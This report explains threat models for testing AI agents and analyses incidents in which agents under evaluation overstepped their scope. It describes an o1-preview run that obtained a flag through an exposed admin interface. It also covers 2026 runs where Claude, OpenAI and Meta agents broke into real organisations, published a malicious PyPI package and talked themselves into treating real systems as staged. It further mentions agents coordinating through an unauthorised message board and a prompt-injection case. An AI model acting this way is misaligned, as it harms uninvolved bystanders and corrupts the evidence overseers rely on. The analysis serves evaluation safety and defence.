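# Threat models for testing AI agents: risks that come from the evaluation itself

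## How AI agents are tested, and what a threat model is

An AI agent is an AI model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a code editor. Developers, government institutes and specialist contractors test agents before release to learn whether they work and whether they can do anything dangerous. The tests have become harder as agents have improved. To test a strong agent, evaluators now give it a computer, a difficult goal and a lot of time, and they often turn off protections that the public version would have.

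That arrangement can itself cause harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that agents broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests that year. To understand how a test could lead to this, it helps to know what a test consists of.

### One run, from task to decision

In many AI evaluations, the model answers questions and receives a grade. A best-practice document hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute (NAAIMES, 2026) distinguishes agent evaluations from these. Agent evaluations involve tools and long tasks, so the evaluator also has to consider how reliable the agent is, what software surrounds the model, and how to configure the environment it works in.

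Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent can break into a badly secured server. She first creates the task by setting up a practice server with a weakness and putting a secret string on it. The agent succeeds if it hands in the string. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends tasks where two experts would independently agree on whether an attempt passed. She then writes instructions that describe the agent's situation and goal. If she is careful, they also state the scope, meaning the systems and actions she authorises for the test.

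A language model on its own only produces text. The harness is the software that turns that text into action. It passes the instructions to the model, reads the reply, runs any command it contains, returns the result, and repeats, sometimes hundreds of times. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) used a simple loop of this kind in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. Most of them work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Their agents had a command line and Python for tasks that needed a working computer. When the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens (fragments of text, often shorter than a word), the harness replaced the older part with a summary that the model wrote, so the run could continue well past the amount of text the model can take in at once.

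As Anthropic points out, a score for "an agent" measures the model and the harness together, so a better harness can raise the score.

The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that should keep its actions from reaching anything outside. For example, according to OpenAI's system card for the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, the cloud version of the agent works inside an isolated container, in effect its own small computer, with network access off by default. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) defines the sandboxes used in testing as controlled and *instrumented* environments, meaning that they record what happens as well as confine it. The test environment consists of the sandbox, the practice server, the network between them, any passwords, the task files and the logs.

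The run ends when the agent submits the right string, gives up, or uses up its allowance. A scorer, which may be a program, a second model or a person, then decides whether the agent passed. For a secret string, a program that compares two pieces of text is enough. The evaluator also keeps the transcript, a record of what the agent was told, wrote and did.

The transcript may not match the final state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database. Scores can also mislead in either direction. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer. An agent can also pass by a route that the task was not meant to measure, and a scorer that only compares strings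 will not detect this.

Evaluators learn little from one run, because the same agent behaves differently each time. An agent that succeeds in 75% of runs will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³). Evaluators therefore repeat each task; McFadyen and colleagues ran each task five times under each set of conditions.

Developers then use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tests models for two levels of dangerous capability. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them while it is still in development. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the group can recommend deployment, more evaluation, or stronger protections, and the company's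 leadership makes the final decision. A misleading score can therefore lead a company to release a model it should have held back, or to hold back one it could have released.

### Flags and ranges

The break-in task above is a capture-the-flag task, a format that AI evaluators borrowed from hacking competitions. The secret string is the flag. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, by Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, recommends the format for measuring narrow skills, such as finding a weakness in one program. The format is practical because evaluators can score a task by checking whether the agent found the flag.

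Real attacks take more than one skill. An intruder who gets into one machine has to find the next, obtain passwords, and keep going for hours or days. To test that, evaluators build a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network and has 32 steps, from looking around to taking over the whole network. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* the estimate is that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. The scorer counts the steps the agent completed, so a partial success still yields information. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version of the same model managed 6 of 10 and also completed AISI's other range, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

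AISI's ranges had no defenders, no defensive software, and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing a range doesn't show that a model could get through a well-guarded network. A range that scores only progress also rewards an agent for trying everything it can reach, and never for holding back.

In both formats, the agent's task is to break into something, and the instructions usually leave the method open. A break-in is a sign of trouble in most software, but in a security test it is the assignment, so only the scope separates the intended target from everything else on the network.

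### Why evaluators take the limits off

Companies release models with safeguards such as training to refuse harmful requests, input and output filters, and monitoring. Testing a model with all of these on mostly measures how well the safeguards work. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, and someone may later find a way around the refusal. OpenAI's framework therefore aims to measure "the full extent" of what a model can do, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for running security tests without its release safeguards.

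"Safeguards off" can mean different things, though. The Claude models in Anthropic's 2026 incidents ran without the usual filters and monitoring but had kept their safety training. Anthropic sometimes also tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack that training. For its o1 models in 2024, OpenAI used research versions that had not gone through the launch candidates' additional safety training. An agent without filters but with safety training may still decline a step it recognises as harmful, but the evaluator has less reason to count on that with a helpful-only version.

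Evaluators also raise the token budget (the number of tokens a model may use on a task), because a small budget can hide an ability. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested finished The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. On AISI's shorter security tasks, a budget of 2.5 million tokens let one recent model complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take a human about 40 minutes. With 50 million tokens, it could do the same for tasks that take a human about 4 hours. A larger budget can also change a decision. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time on a small budget but might reach 30% on a large one, and so cross a threshold that it had seemed well short of.

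Long runs help much more on some tasks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget above its usual level added nearly 12 percentage points on hard mathematics problems, but only about 0.3 points on medical conversations and 0.3 percentage points on a software-engineering benchmark. On capture-the-flag tasks, all ten models were still improving at the 50-million-token limit. Evaluators who want to compare models over several years may prefer a small fixed budget. AISI uses one for its trend lines, while acknowledging that it understates what the models can do. But for estimating the most a model could do in security, the evidence favours long runs. They are also affordable, at an average of around $10 per run with a 50-million-token limit, according to AISI.

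The best measurement therefore comes from an agent with attack tools, a difficult goal, few filters and a long time to try. Anthropic says that testing without the release safeguards is safe only if the evaluation is properly contained. Containment depends on what the evaluator anticipated, and security engineers have a standard way to set that out, called a threat model.

### The parts of a threat model

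A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, who or what could harm it, by which path, and what stands in the way. Consider a couple who go on holiday and leave their front-door key with a plumber, who is to replace the bathroom. They keep jewellery and family papers in the study. Their threat model has six parts:

- What they want to protect: the jewellery and the papers.
- Who could harm it: the plumber, or anyone who borrows his key.
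- The path: through the front door and along the hall to the study.
- The trust boundary: the study door, where the part of the house that the plumber needs ends and the part that he doesn't need begins.
- The effect: a theft, or water damage.
- The control: a lock on the study door.

The list quickly shows which precautions would help. An expensive lock on the front door would not, since the plumber has the key. Even an honest plumber could cut the wrong pipe, which can ruin the papers and perhaps the ceiling of the neighbours downstairs, who never agreed to the work. The list applies only to this fortnight, because the couple will face different dangers and need different precautions once they are home and have the key back.

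In computing, a trust boundary is a line between components where any data or commands that cross must be checked. The wall of a sandbox is a trust boundary. The line between the agent and the scorer, the program that marks its work, is another, because the mark is meaningless if the agent can alter the scorer.

### A broken task in 2024

An early case shows all six parts in a real test. In September 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the system card for its o1 models, a report on their abilities and safety tests. It described one attempt at a capture-the-flag task by a version of o1-preview without the final safety training. The agent was supposed to find and exploit a weakness in a program on a practice machine, but a bug in the test infrastructure kept the machine from starting, so the task was impossible as written.

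While searching the network for the missing machine, the agent found an administrative interface of the computer that hosted the test. A misconfiguration had left the interface open to the agent. The agent used it to find the broken practice machine and briefly tried to repair the machine. When that failed, it obtained the flag through the interface, without attacking the program the task was about.

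In this threat model, the evaluator needed to protect the host computer and the meaning of the score. The agent could harm both without ill will. It reached the host from the practice network because no control kept it away from the administrative interface. As a result, the flag it obtained was not evidence of the skill being tested.

OpenAI called the behaviour benign and within the range of ordinary troubleshooting. It added that its infrastructure did not rely on that boundary for security and had remained secure. This is a reasonable answer about the security of the infrastructure, since it means OpenAI had planned for the boundary to fail. But it doesn't address whether the score is valid, because the score depended on the agent solving the task as intended.

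At the time, it was reasonable to treat the episode as a curiosity. OpenAI reported no effect on anyone outside, and the models were weak at this kind of work. The final o1-preview solved 43% of the high-school-level tasks, none of the college-level tasks and 7.3% of the professional ones, with 12 attempts per task and at most 60 rounds of tool use per attempt. OpenAI rated its cybersecurity risk "Low". Shortcuts that the contest organisers had not foreseen were also common, making up most of the o1 models' solutions to the harder tasks. The Decoder's news report *OpenAI classifies o1 AI models as medium risk for persuasion and bioweapons* presented the case as a display of "surprising abilities" in a model that tried to trick its evaluators.

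That framing gives the model too much credit. The environment had two faults. The task could not be solved, and an interface that should have been closed was open. Without the open interface, the agent could not have reached the flag this way. The model contributed persistence and a readiness to use access that nobody had meant to give it. OpenAI compared the run to "instrumental convergence", the idea that an agent with almost any goal has reason to gather resources that help it reach that goal, and observed that better reasoning had made such workarounds more frequent.

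By 2026 agents were far more capable, their runs were far longer, and some open paths led beyond the evaluator's own host. The threat models in OpenAI's framework deal mainly with the severe harm a model's abilities could cause in the world. The o1 run raises the prior question of what can go wrong because of the test itself.

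## How a threat model for a test differs from one for deployment

A threat model for a deployed agent usually begins with an outside attacker. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists strangers who type malicious requests, people who hide instructions in web pages, suppliers of tampered software, insiders, and anyone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. It recommends checking every command the model issues, because an attacker may have steered it.

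In a test, the agent may not need an attacker to steer it, because the evaluator has already asked it to break into something, removed some of its filters and given it plenty of time. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, compared five earlier surveys and found that none focused on the boundary around an agent under test, though two covered it in part. *AI Sandboxes*, which three researchers at Fujitsu Research of Europe published in June 2026, starts from that boundary.

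### Threats to an experiment

The paper describes a threat in six parts, similar to the six in the plumber's case: the actor (with its goal, knowledge and abilities), the path, the boundary violated, the component reached, the impact and the control record. The component is always part of the experiment, such as the system under test, the simulated environment, the monitoring, the means of stopping a run, or the stored results.

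The control record is the most demanding part, because the evaluator has to show that the control was active during the run in question and state what risk remains. A firewall rule in a design document isn't enough. For an emergency stop on a robot, the record would contain the event that triggered the stop, the time the relay took, and the position in which the robot came to rest. The stop doesn't count as an independent control if its command waits in the same queue as the robot's other commands, because a jam in that queue would block it too.

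The paper sorts threats into ten classes by actor.

| Actor | What can happen | Some of the proposed controls |
|---|---|---|
| T1. The system under test, if misaligned or malicious | It inflates its score, hides unsafe behaviour, misuses tools or escapes | Narrow permissions, tests of outgoing connections |
| T2. An outside attacker | Theft of the model, or disruption of the test | Penetration tests, reviews of access |
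| T3. Another user of shared hardware | Data leaks from one user's machines to another's | Isolation tests, dedicated hardware |
| T4. An insider | Altered logs, or a report of the favourable runs only | Separate roles, logs that nobody can edit |
| T5. The supplier of a compromised component | A poisoned package or map changes the simulated world | Signed components, fixed versions |
| T6. An attacker on the link to physical equipment | False readings, or commands to real machinery | Signed readings, physical interlocks |
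| T7. An attacker on the sensors | The test records a scene that did not exist | Redundant sensors, plausibility checks |
| T8. A competitor for a high benchmark score | A system tuned to public tasks looks better than it is | Private tasks, independent retests |
| T9. A careless or hostile handler of data | Private data or passwords leak from the logs | Deleting what nobody needs, scans for secrets |
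| T10. A decision-maker who over-reads the result | A narrow test passes for proof that release is safe | A written statement of what the result covers |

Classes T6 and T7 are there because the paper is mainly about robots, vehicles and industrial plants, and they rarely apply to tests of coding agents. T10 belongs in the list of attackers, though it may look out of place, because an executive who takes "did not finish the range" to mean "cannot attack a company" can cause the same bad decision as someone who forges a log.

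The list has no entry for honest mistakes by evaluators. Misconfiguration appears only as a risk that remains after the controls against escape, and T1 assumes that the agent is misaligned or malicious. An agent that is falsely told it has no internet access, and then attacks a real server believing the server is simulated, fits none of the ten descriptions well. This omission is serious because all four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records occurred in tests where the instructions described a simulation without internet access.

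### Grading what a sandbox can support

The paper also proposes measuring sandboxes on fifteen dimensions. Five are core properties: the realism of the simulated world, control over what varies, the ability to observe what happened, containment, and reproducibility. Seven cover realism and integration in more detail, including timing, networks and the range of attacks tried. The last three are scale, openness to audit, and records of who approved what. A reviewer grades each dimension "Strong", "Moderate", "Weak" or "Absent" relative to a particular claim. A fifth mark, "Unclear", counts as "Absent" when the reviewer decides what the evidence supports.

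The grades combine by a weakest-link rule. If D is the claim, Rel(D) the set of dimensions that the claim cannot do without, and e(d) the grade on dimension d, then the support for the claim is at most

L(D) = min e(d), taken over all d in Rel(D).

One of the paper's four worked cases concerns agents in WebArena and ToolSandbox, two public test environments with imitation websites and tools. Suppose an agent completes most of the tasks, and someone concludes that it is safe to use with real accounts. If the records are complete, the paper rates observation and reproducibility "Strong". But if the tests contained no hidden malicious instructions, it rates the range of attacks "Weak" and evidence that the permission limits would hold on a real account "Absent". The conclusion is therefore unsupported, and running ten thousand more tasks of the same kind wouldn't change that. The evidence does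 support the narrower claim that the agent completed these tasks with its sandbox permissions.

Under this rule, tampering creates false confidence only if it raises the grade of every dimension with the lowest grade. If containment is "Weak" and the agent doctors a log so that reproducibility looks "Strong", the minimum stays at "Weak" and the decision doesn't change.

A weakest-link rule gives only an upper limit on overall protection, because several mediocre controls can together provide poor protection. Raftari (2026), in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, scores six layers of protection from 0 to 1 and considers both the minimum and the product. If all six layers score 0.9, the minimum is 0.9, but the product, the chance that all of them hold, is about 0.53. The product is valid only if the layers fail independently, and layers that depend on the same password or server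 do not.

*AI Sandboxes* contains no new experiments. The researchers reviewed the literature, assigned the grades themselves, and worked out what four described configurations could support. Deciding which dimensions are necessary is still a judgement. They forbid dropping a dimension just because its grade is inconvenient, but a reviewer under pressure to approve a release could still find another reason. So the framework is a good checklist for reviewing a test, but so far only argument supports its usefulness for preventing incidents.

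### Four classes of harm

Sorting by actor helps an evaluator think of dangers in advance. To decide whom to warn and what to repair, it is more useful to sort by what the test harms. *AI Sandboxes* separates outward harm from corrupted evidence. For agent tests, outward harm needs splitting further, because an agent that reads a password it shouldn't have is a different problem from one that uses the password on a stranger's server. That gives four classes:

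- Excess access: the agent obtains permissions or information that the evaluator did not mean to give it, for example an administrator's password in a settings file.
- External effects: the agent's actions reach people or systems outside the test, for example a real company's server that the agent takes for a practice target.
- Damage to the evaluator's infrastructure: the agent harms the machines or services that run the test, for example by filling a shared disk so that other teams' work stops.
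- Corrupted evidence: the result no longer measures what the evaluator wanted to know, for example because the agent copied the answer from a file that the scorer uses.

One run can belong to several classes. The o1-preview run of 2024 involved excess access and corrupted evidence, but no effects outside the test. Excess access often comes first because it can lead to the other harms. Evidence can also be corrupted without excess access, for instance when a bug in the scorer rejects correct answers and makes a capable agent look weak.

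### One coding agent in two settings

Suppose a developer has built a coding agent that reads a code repository, edits files, installs software packages and runs programs. After release, an insurance company will use it to fix bugs in its claims software. Before release, an evaluator gives the agent copies of programs with known weaknesses and asks it to write working attacks against them. A program scores the attempts.

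| | At the insurance company | In the pre-release test |
|---|---|---|
| Likely adversary | A malicious user, or an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads | Usually nobody outside; the agent itself may go too far in pursuing the task |
| Safeguards | Safety training, filters, monitoring | Often no filters, sometimes no safety training |
| Access | The company's code, data and passwords | Attack tools, practice targets, the evaluator's shared services |
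| Incentive to obtain a score | Weaker: the user wants working software, though automated checks may stand in for that | Strong: the scorer decides whether the attempt passed |
| Tasks that may be unsolvable | Some, but the user can change the request | Some, by design or through a fault, often with nobody to ask |
| Simultaneous runs | A few in any one repository | Possibly hundreds or more on the same infrastructure |
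| Bystanders who never consented | The company's clients, whose data it holds | Anyone whose systems the agent can reach by mistake |
| Monitoring | Filters and alerts, plus users who notice odd results | Sometimes reduced; people may read the transcripts only later |
| What is lost | Customer data and working systems | The basis for a release decision |

The difference in the first row changes how the agent should behave. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) distinguishes a well-meaning user who doesn't see that a request is dangerous, a malicious user, and a well-meaning user whose agent reads text planted by an attacker. The agent should notice the danger in the first case and refuse in the second. The evaluator is a fourth kind of user. She deliberately asks for an attack, but unlike the malicious user she is entitled to, so a refusal is no use to her. She needs the agent to attack the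 practice target and nothing else, so the test has to rely on its scope to prevent much of the harm that refusal prevents in deployment.

The reasons for turning off filters in a test don't apply to monitoring that only alerts a person. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a security test and broke into systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, OpenAI had switched off both the filters and the monitoring meant to catch agents acting outside their sandbox. A separate security tool did raise an alert on June 27, but staff on duty decided the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). So the threat model should also name the person who will stop a test and the signs that require them to stop it.

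The pressure to obtain a score grows when the task can't be solved. At the insurance company, an agent that can't fix a bug can say so, and an employee will look at the problem. In a test, that answer normally scores the same as any other failure, so an agent trained to succeed has reason to keep searching, possibly in places it shouldn't. Raftari recommends giving the agent permitted ways to end a run, such as reporting that it is blocked or asking for a review. This takes little effort, but an evaluator would have to check that agents don't start giving up on difficult tasks they could have finished.

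When an evaluator runs many attempts at once, the agents may coordinate, and she will miss this if she analyses one run at a time. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised shared message board. Agents can leave messages anywhere that several runs can write, even if each run has its own sandbox and keeps no memory after it ends. In deployment, the insurance company may also run several agents, but its employees would usually expect them to work on the same code.

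Bystanders are worse off in a test than in deployment. The insurance company signed a contract, can limit what the agent reaches, and gets something in return for the risk. Its clients didn't choose the agent, but they can hold the company to account. A stranger whose server the test reaches has no such relationship with the evaluator and may not know that a test is going on. Besides Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached a customer of the cloud-computing company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service, according to Axios.

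The agent in a test may also never become a product. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that an internal research prototype, not intended for release, primarily drove the incident. Plans for a cautious release do not protect against the risks of a test, because the test happens before any release.

### Where deployment is more dangerous

These differences don't make testing riskier than deployment overall. After release, the coding agent encounters people who want to misuse it and who can try again when they fail. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a user who asks a coding assistant to set up a popular project. An attacker has added a sentence to the project's description that tells AI systems to download and run a program. The assistant follows this sentence as a command instead of treating it only as information, and no control checks the command before it runs. In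 a closed test, the agent encounters such an attack only if the evaluator includes one.

A deployed agent works with real data and passwords. In a test, an evaluator can fill a practice company with invented clients, give each run a password that expires within hours, and delete everything afterwards. An insurance company that deploys an agent can't delete its claims records, and its passwords may stay valid for months. If an attacker plants instructions in the agent's long-term memory or steals a password with wide permissions, the harm can continue long after the task ends.

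Tests and deployment also differ in scale. If an agent makes a harmful mistake once in 100,000 tasks, an evaluator who runs 5,000 tasks will probably never see it, but customers who run a million tasks a day will see it about ten times daily. This is why the last row of the table matters so much. If a test result is misleading, the evaluator loses some work, and customers may bear the consequences.

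### How to attribute the harm

When an agent causes harm during a test, people tend to blame either the model or a badly built test. OpenAI's summary of the Hugging Face incident offers support for both explanations. The models ran under reduced safeguards and acted against the goals of their tasks, and shared infrastructure had vulnerabilities they could exploit. Listing these contributing factors doesn't show which of them the harm depended on.

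That takes two comparisons. Keep the model and change the environment, for example by closing the connection through which the agent got out. Then restore the original environment and change the model. (The second comparison needs decoy servers, since nobody should repeat an attack on a real company to find out who was at fault.)

Suppose the coding agent leaves its sandbox in 8 of 100 runs. Closing the connection prevents all eight escapes, and so does replacing the model while leaving the connection open. If we blamed each factor for the percentage of escapes that its removal prevents, the total would be 200%. The shares overlap because each escape needed both an open connection and a model that would use it, so there is no good answer to what percentage was due to the model.

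*Reward Hacking and Agent Containment Failure* (Ozer, Erenay and Berber, 2026) simulates incidents that reach outside the test environment. Each incident requires five events in a row: the agent takes a forbidden shortcut, gets out of its sandbox, gains usable access, keeps it long enough, and escapes detection. The probability of an incident is the product of the five events' probabilities, so it is zero if any of them is zero. Over 100,000 simulated runs per configuration, incidents occurred in about 2.5% of runs with weak controls and 0.3% with strong controls at every layer. Where monitoring was weakest, the rate rose from zero for the least capable agents to 6.2% for the most capable. All the inputs are assumptions, and multiplying the probabilities assumes that all five events are necessary. The simulation therefore illustrates the logic but provides no evidence about how real incidents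 happen.

Comparing different models in the same environment, and the same model across environments, can help show whether the problem lies in the environment or the model. If every model of similar ability leaves the sandbox through an open connection, the first one to do so is not unusual, and the evaluator should fix the connection. The evaluator should investigate the model itself if it causes trouble in several well-built environments where other models do not.

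To learn whether the first model was unusually willing to leave the sandbox, the evaluator needs to replace it with a model of similar ability but different training. A much weaker model may stay in the sandbox only because it can't find the way out, which would show only that the harm took skill. To test the effect of the safeguards, she also needs to run the first model in the same environment with the filters turned back on. Otherwise she may blame the model for harm that occurred because she had turned them off.

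The meaning of "change the environment" can also depend on whether a model's internet access was intended. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* distinguishes cases in which a misconfiguration gave models internet access from one in which the UK AI Security Institute had granted it on purpose. The obvious change in the misconfigured tests is to close the connection. If the access was deliberate, the evaluator would instead vary the limits on its use or the wording of the scope.

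Testing for rare harms takes many runs. If an agent causes harm in one run out of a thousand, an evaluator who repairs the environment needs about 3,000 runs without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen. Raftari proposes a larger experiment, with several models and harnesses, that varies five factors together, including whether the task can be solved and whether the instructions describe the network correctly. The paper reports no results from this experiment.

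Claims about what the incidents reveal should stay modest until someone runs these two comparisons. *AI Safety* (2026) argues that the 2026 cases, despite their unusual conditions, reveal the kind of misaligned goals that agents pursue when no harness stops them. The cases show only what these particular agents did when nothing stopped them. The comparisons would test whether other models would have done the same, and whether these agents would have done so with accurate instructions.

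A risk can be distinct from the system under test in a strict or a practical sense. In the strict sense, the harm would have happened with any model in the sandbox, as when a thief gets in through an exposed service and copies the logs. The 2026 incidents don't meet that standard, because the agents' own actions caused the harm. In the practical sense, the evaluator can remove the risk without changing the model, by closing a connection, separating the runs or moving the scorer out of reach. The o1-preview run meets this standard, even though what happened also depended on the model's persistence. The practical sense is more useful to someone preparing to run a test. But fixing the test environment doesn't show that the model is ready for release, because a customer's network may have the same fault.

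## Tests connected to the internet by mistake: the Irregular incidents

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests that Irregular had built. The instructions in Anthropic's tests described a simulation without internet access, and OpenAI's models were also told they had none. The connection was in fact open, so the agents could reach outside systems without breaking out of a sandbox.

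### How a closed test came to be open

Irregular tests models shortly before release. According to its *Addressing Recent Incidents*, in a typical job the new model and at least one other model, for comparison, carry out thousands of simulated attacks within 48 to 72 hours. The incidents arose in one of Irregular's most elaborate sets of tests, which measures whether a model can carry out a multi-stage attack on its own.

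Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says neither knew about it. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said the tests had run without configured isolation controls and that Irregular corrected this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026).

Anthropic's instructions made the mistake more dangerous. They didn't limit where the agent could look for the flag, and the only boundary they mentioned was a lack of internet access, when the agent was in fact connected. If an agent is told it has no internet access and then opens a working website, either the instructions are wrong or the website is part of the exercise. Practice networks often contain realistic imitations of companies, so the second explanation isn't absurd, and accepting it lets the agent continue its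 task.

### Six runs out of 141,006

Anthropic looked for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21. On July 23 it began searching the records of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and it stopped all its security evaluations the same day. By July 24 it had found six runs in which Claude had entered real systems. Anthropic grouped them into three incidents because four had affected the same organisation. The earliest dated from April.

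Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. By then it had made contact with two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The earliest intrusion went unnoticed for about three months. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That seems fair, since an unrelated event prompted the search. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that the victims face a further difficulty because the party that caused the harm also held the main record of it, and examined that record only after the unrelated event.

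Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, or 0.004%. This rate doesn't measure how likely an agent with an open connection is to attack a stranger, because in most runs the agent probably had no reason to look beyond the practice target. Anthropic gave no breakdown by scenario, but if only 200 of the runs used the scenario that produced four of the attacks, the rate for that scenario would be 2%. Those four runs also shared the same trap, so they are closer to one event than to four independent ones.

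Even if accurate, the rate is high enough to be a concern. If an evaluator carries out 5,000 independent runs at a rate of 1 in 23,500, the chance of at least one such attack is about one in five. Irregular says its own rate is below 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, and it runs thousands of them for each new model.

The count was also too low because the AI agent Anthropic used to search the records missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic found these runs in August while preparing records for METR, and they included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. According to Anthropic, this search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Dividing the seven affected runs by 481 million would not give a meaningful rate, because the transcripts included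 training runs and many evaluations unrelated to security.

### A fictional company with a real namesake

Four of the runs used a scenario in which a malicious employee wants data from a company's database. Irregular invented the company's name and failed to notice that it matched a real, little-known web domain. Irregular says the instructions also gave the internal addresses of the practice target.

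In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against the practice target without finding the flag. It then looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company and found the real company. It downloaded users' email addresses, read private data and deleted a user's account. The attack ended when the site stopped responding. The agent had also come across accounts with names like "ctf", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents left there.

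In the threat model, the boundary that failed was the edge of the practice network, which did not block outgoing connections. A better check of the name would have protected this company, but not the victims of the other incidents.

### A package on a public registry

Claude Mythos 5 was attacking another fictional company when it found a document with instructions for new developers to install a certain software package. The package did not exist on PyPI, the public registry that supplies most Python software. The model decided to publish a harmful package under that name so that the fictional company's machines would install it. Anthropic considers it plausible that the task's designers intended this solution, but doesn't know whether they did. If they did, the practice network needed its own imitation of the registry, with no path to the real one.

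The model reached the real internet after about 30 actions and published the package after about 1,400. In between, it spent most of its time trying to open an account, and at one point tried to obtain money to pay for a phone number. PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour, but by then 15 outside systems had run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. One company's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

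Nobody had picked these companies as targets. Lowenstein Sandler observes that the 15 systems fetched the package during their normal work, and that the agent never directly accessed them. An evaluator who asks only which machines an agent can attack will miss this path, because the harm began when the agent published the package. The damage might have been much greater if the package had had a name that ordinary developers already used.

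Early in the run, the model had written that publishing to the real registry would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but it then persuaded itself otherwise. It did not recognise the organisations that vouched for the identity of the websites it visited, and it took the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. The organisations were genuine and the date was correct. When the security scanners installed the package, the model described them as scripted actors in the exercise.

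### Targets that disappeared

An unreleased Anthropic research model was attacking its practice target when the target reached the environment's 24-hour limit and shut down. The model could no longer complete the task as intended, and it looked for the flag elsewhere.

Unlike Mythos 5, this model tested at length whether the internet it could reach was real, writing about 50,000 tokens on the question. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet. It then scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Its own target machine was missing, and it mistook the machines nearby for other contestants' practice targets. It broke into one company's application. It stopped after it recognised the name of a real company.

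In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognised that it could not finish and tried to end the task, but the command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. The agent tried to end the task seven more times. Between attempts it kept looking for the flag, and it eventually entered a stranger's machine, changed settings there and read one person's private information.

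The environment is more to blame in this incident than in any of the others, because the agent had asked to stop. But a failed command doesn't explain why the agent broke into a machine it knew little about. It raised the possibility that the machines belonged to an unrelated party in only about 1% of its recorded reasoning steps.

The seven runs each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so a person watching would have had time to intervene. The security researcher Charlie Eriksen welcomed the disclosure but was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*).

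### One supplier, several laboratories

Irregular informed OpenAI of a similar incident on July 29, two days after it had heard from Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4 that a fictional target had again shared its name with a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta also learned of its case from Irregular. It was still investigating in August and promised a full report, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*.

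Irregular says the name collision involved "a few" of its customers. Models from competing companies may therefore have repeatedly attacked the same little-known organisation, which had never heard of the tests.

Several laboratories buy the same test from one supplier, and each relies on the supplier to isolate it from the internet. If the test is left connected, every new model that takes it can get online. The problem looks rare to each laboratory, and only the supplier has enough of the records to see the pattern. Even if two laboratories have very different safety plans, a fault in their shared test gets past both.

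A shared supplier can also spread a warning quickly, as Irregular did with OpenAI, but how much this helps depends on what the supplier is willing to disclose. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Globes also mentions Google DeepMind among the laboratories that Irregular's work has reached. Google is therefore an obvious company to ask, but a business relationship with Irregular is not evidence that a Google model attacked anyone.

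Irregular argues that the publicly known cases share one underlying issue and "are not materially separate incidents". In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, the computer scientist Alan Woodward replies that a shared root cause doesn't make them a single incident. Woodward is right. Counting causes helps a supplier decide what to repair, but there were several victims, and they are the people who need a warning. The package and the vanished target also came from different scenarios, and Irregular says almost nothing about either in its account.

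Woodward also objects that Irregular gave three explanations for the name collision: someone overlooked the domain, few people knew of it, and new domains appear all the time. He thinks only one can be the real cause. The first two seem compatible, since an obscure domain is easier to overlook. But he is right that the cause matters, because Irregular's plan to recheck names before every run helps most if somebody registered the domain after the test was designed. Irregular hasn't said whether that happened.

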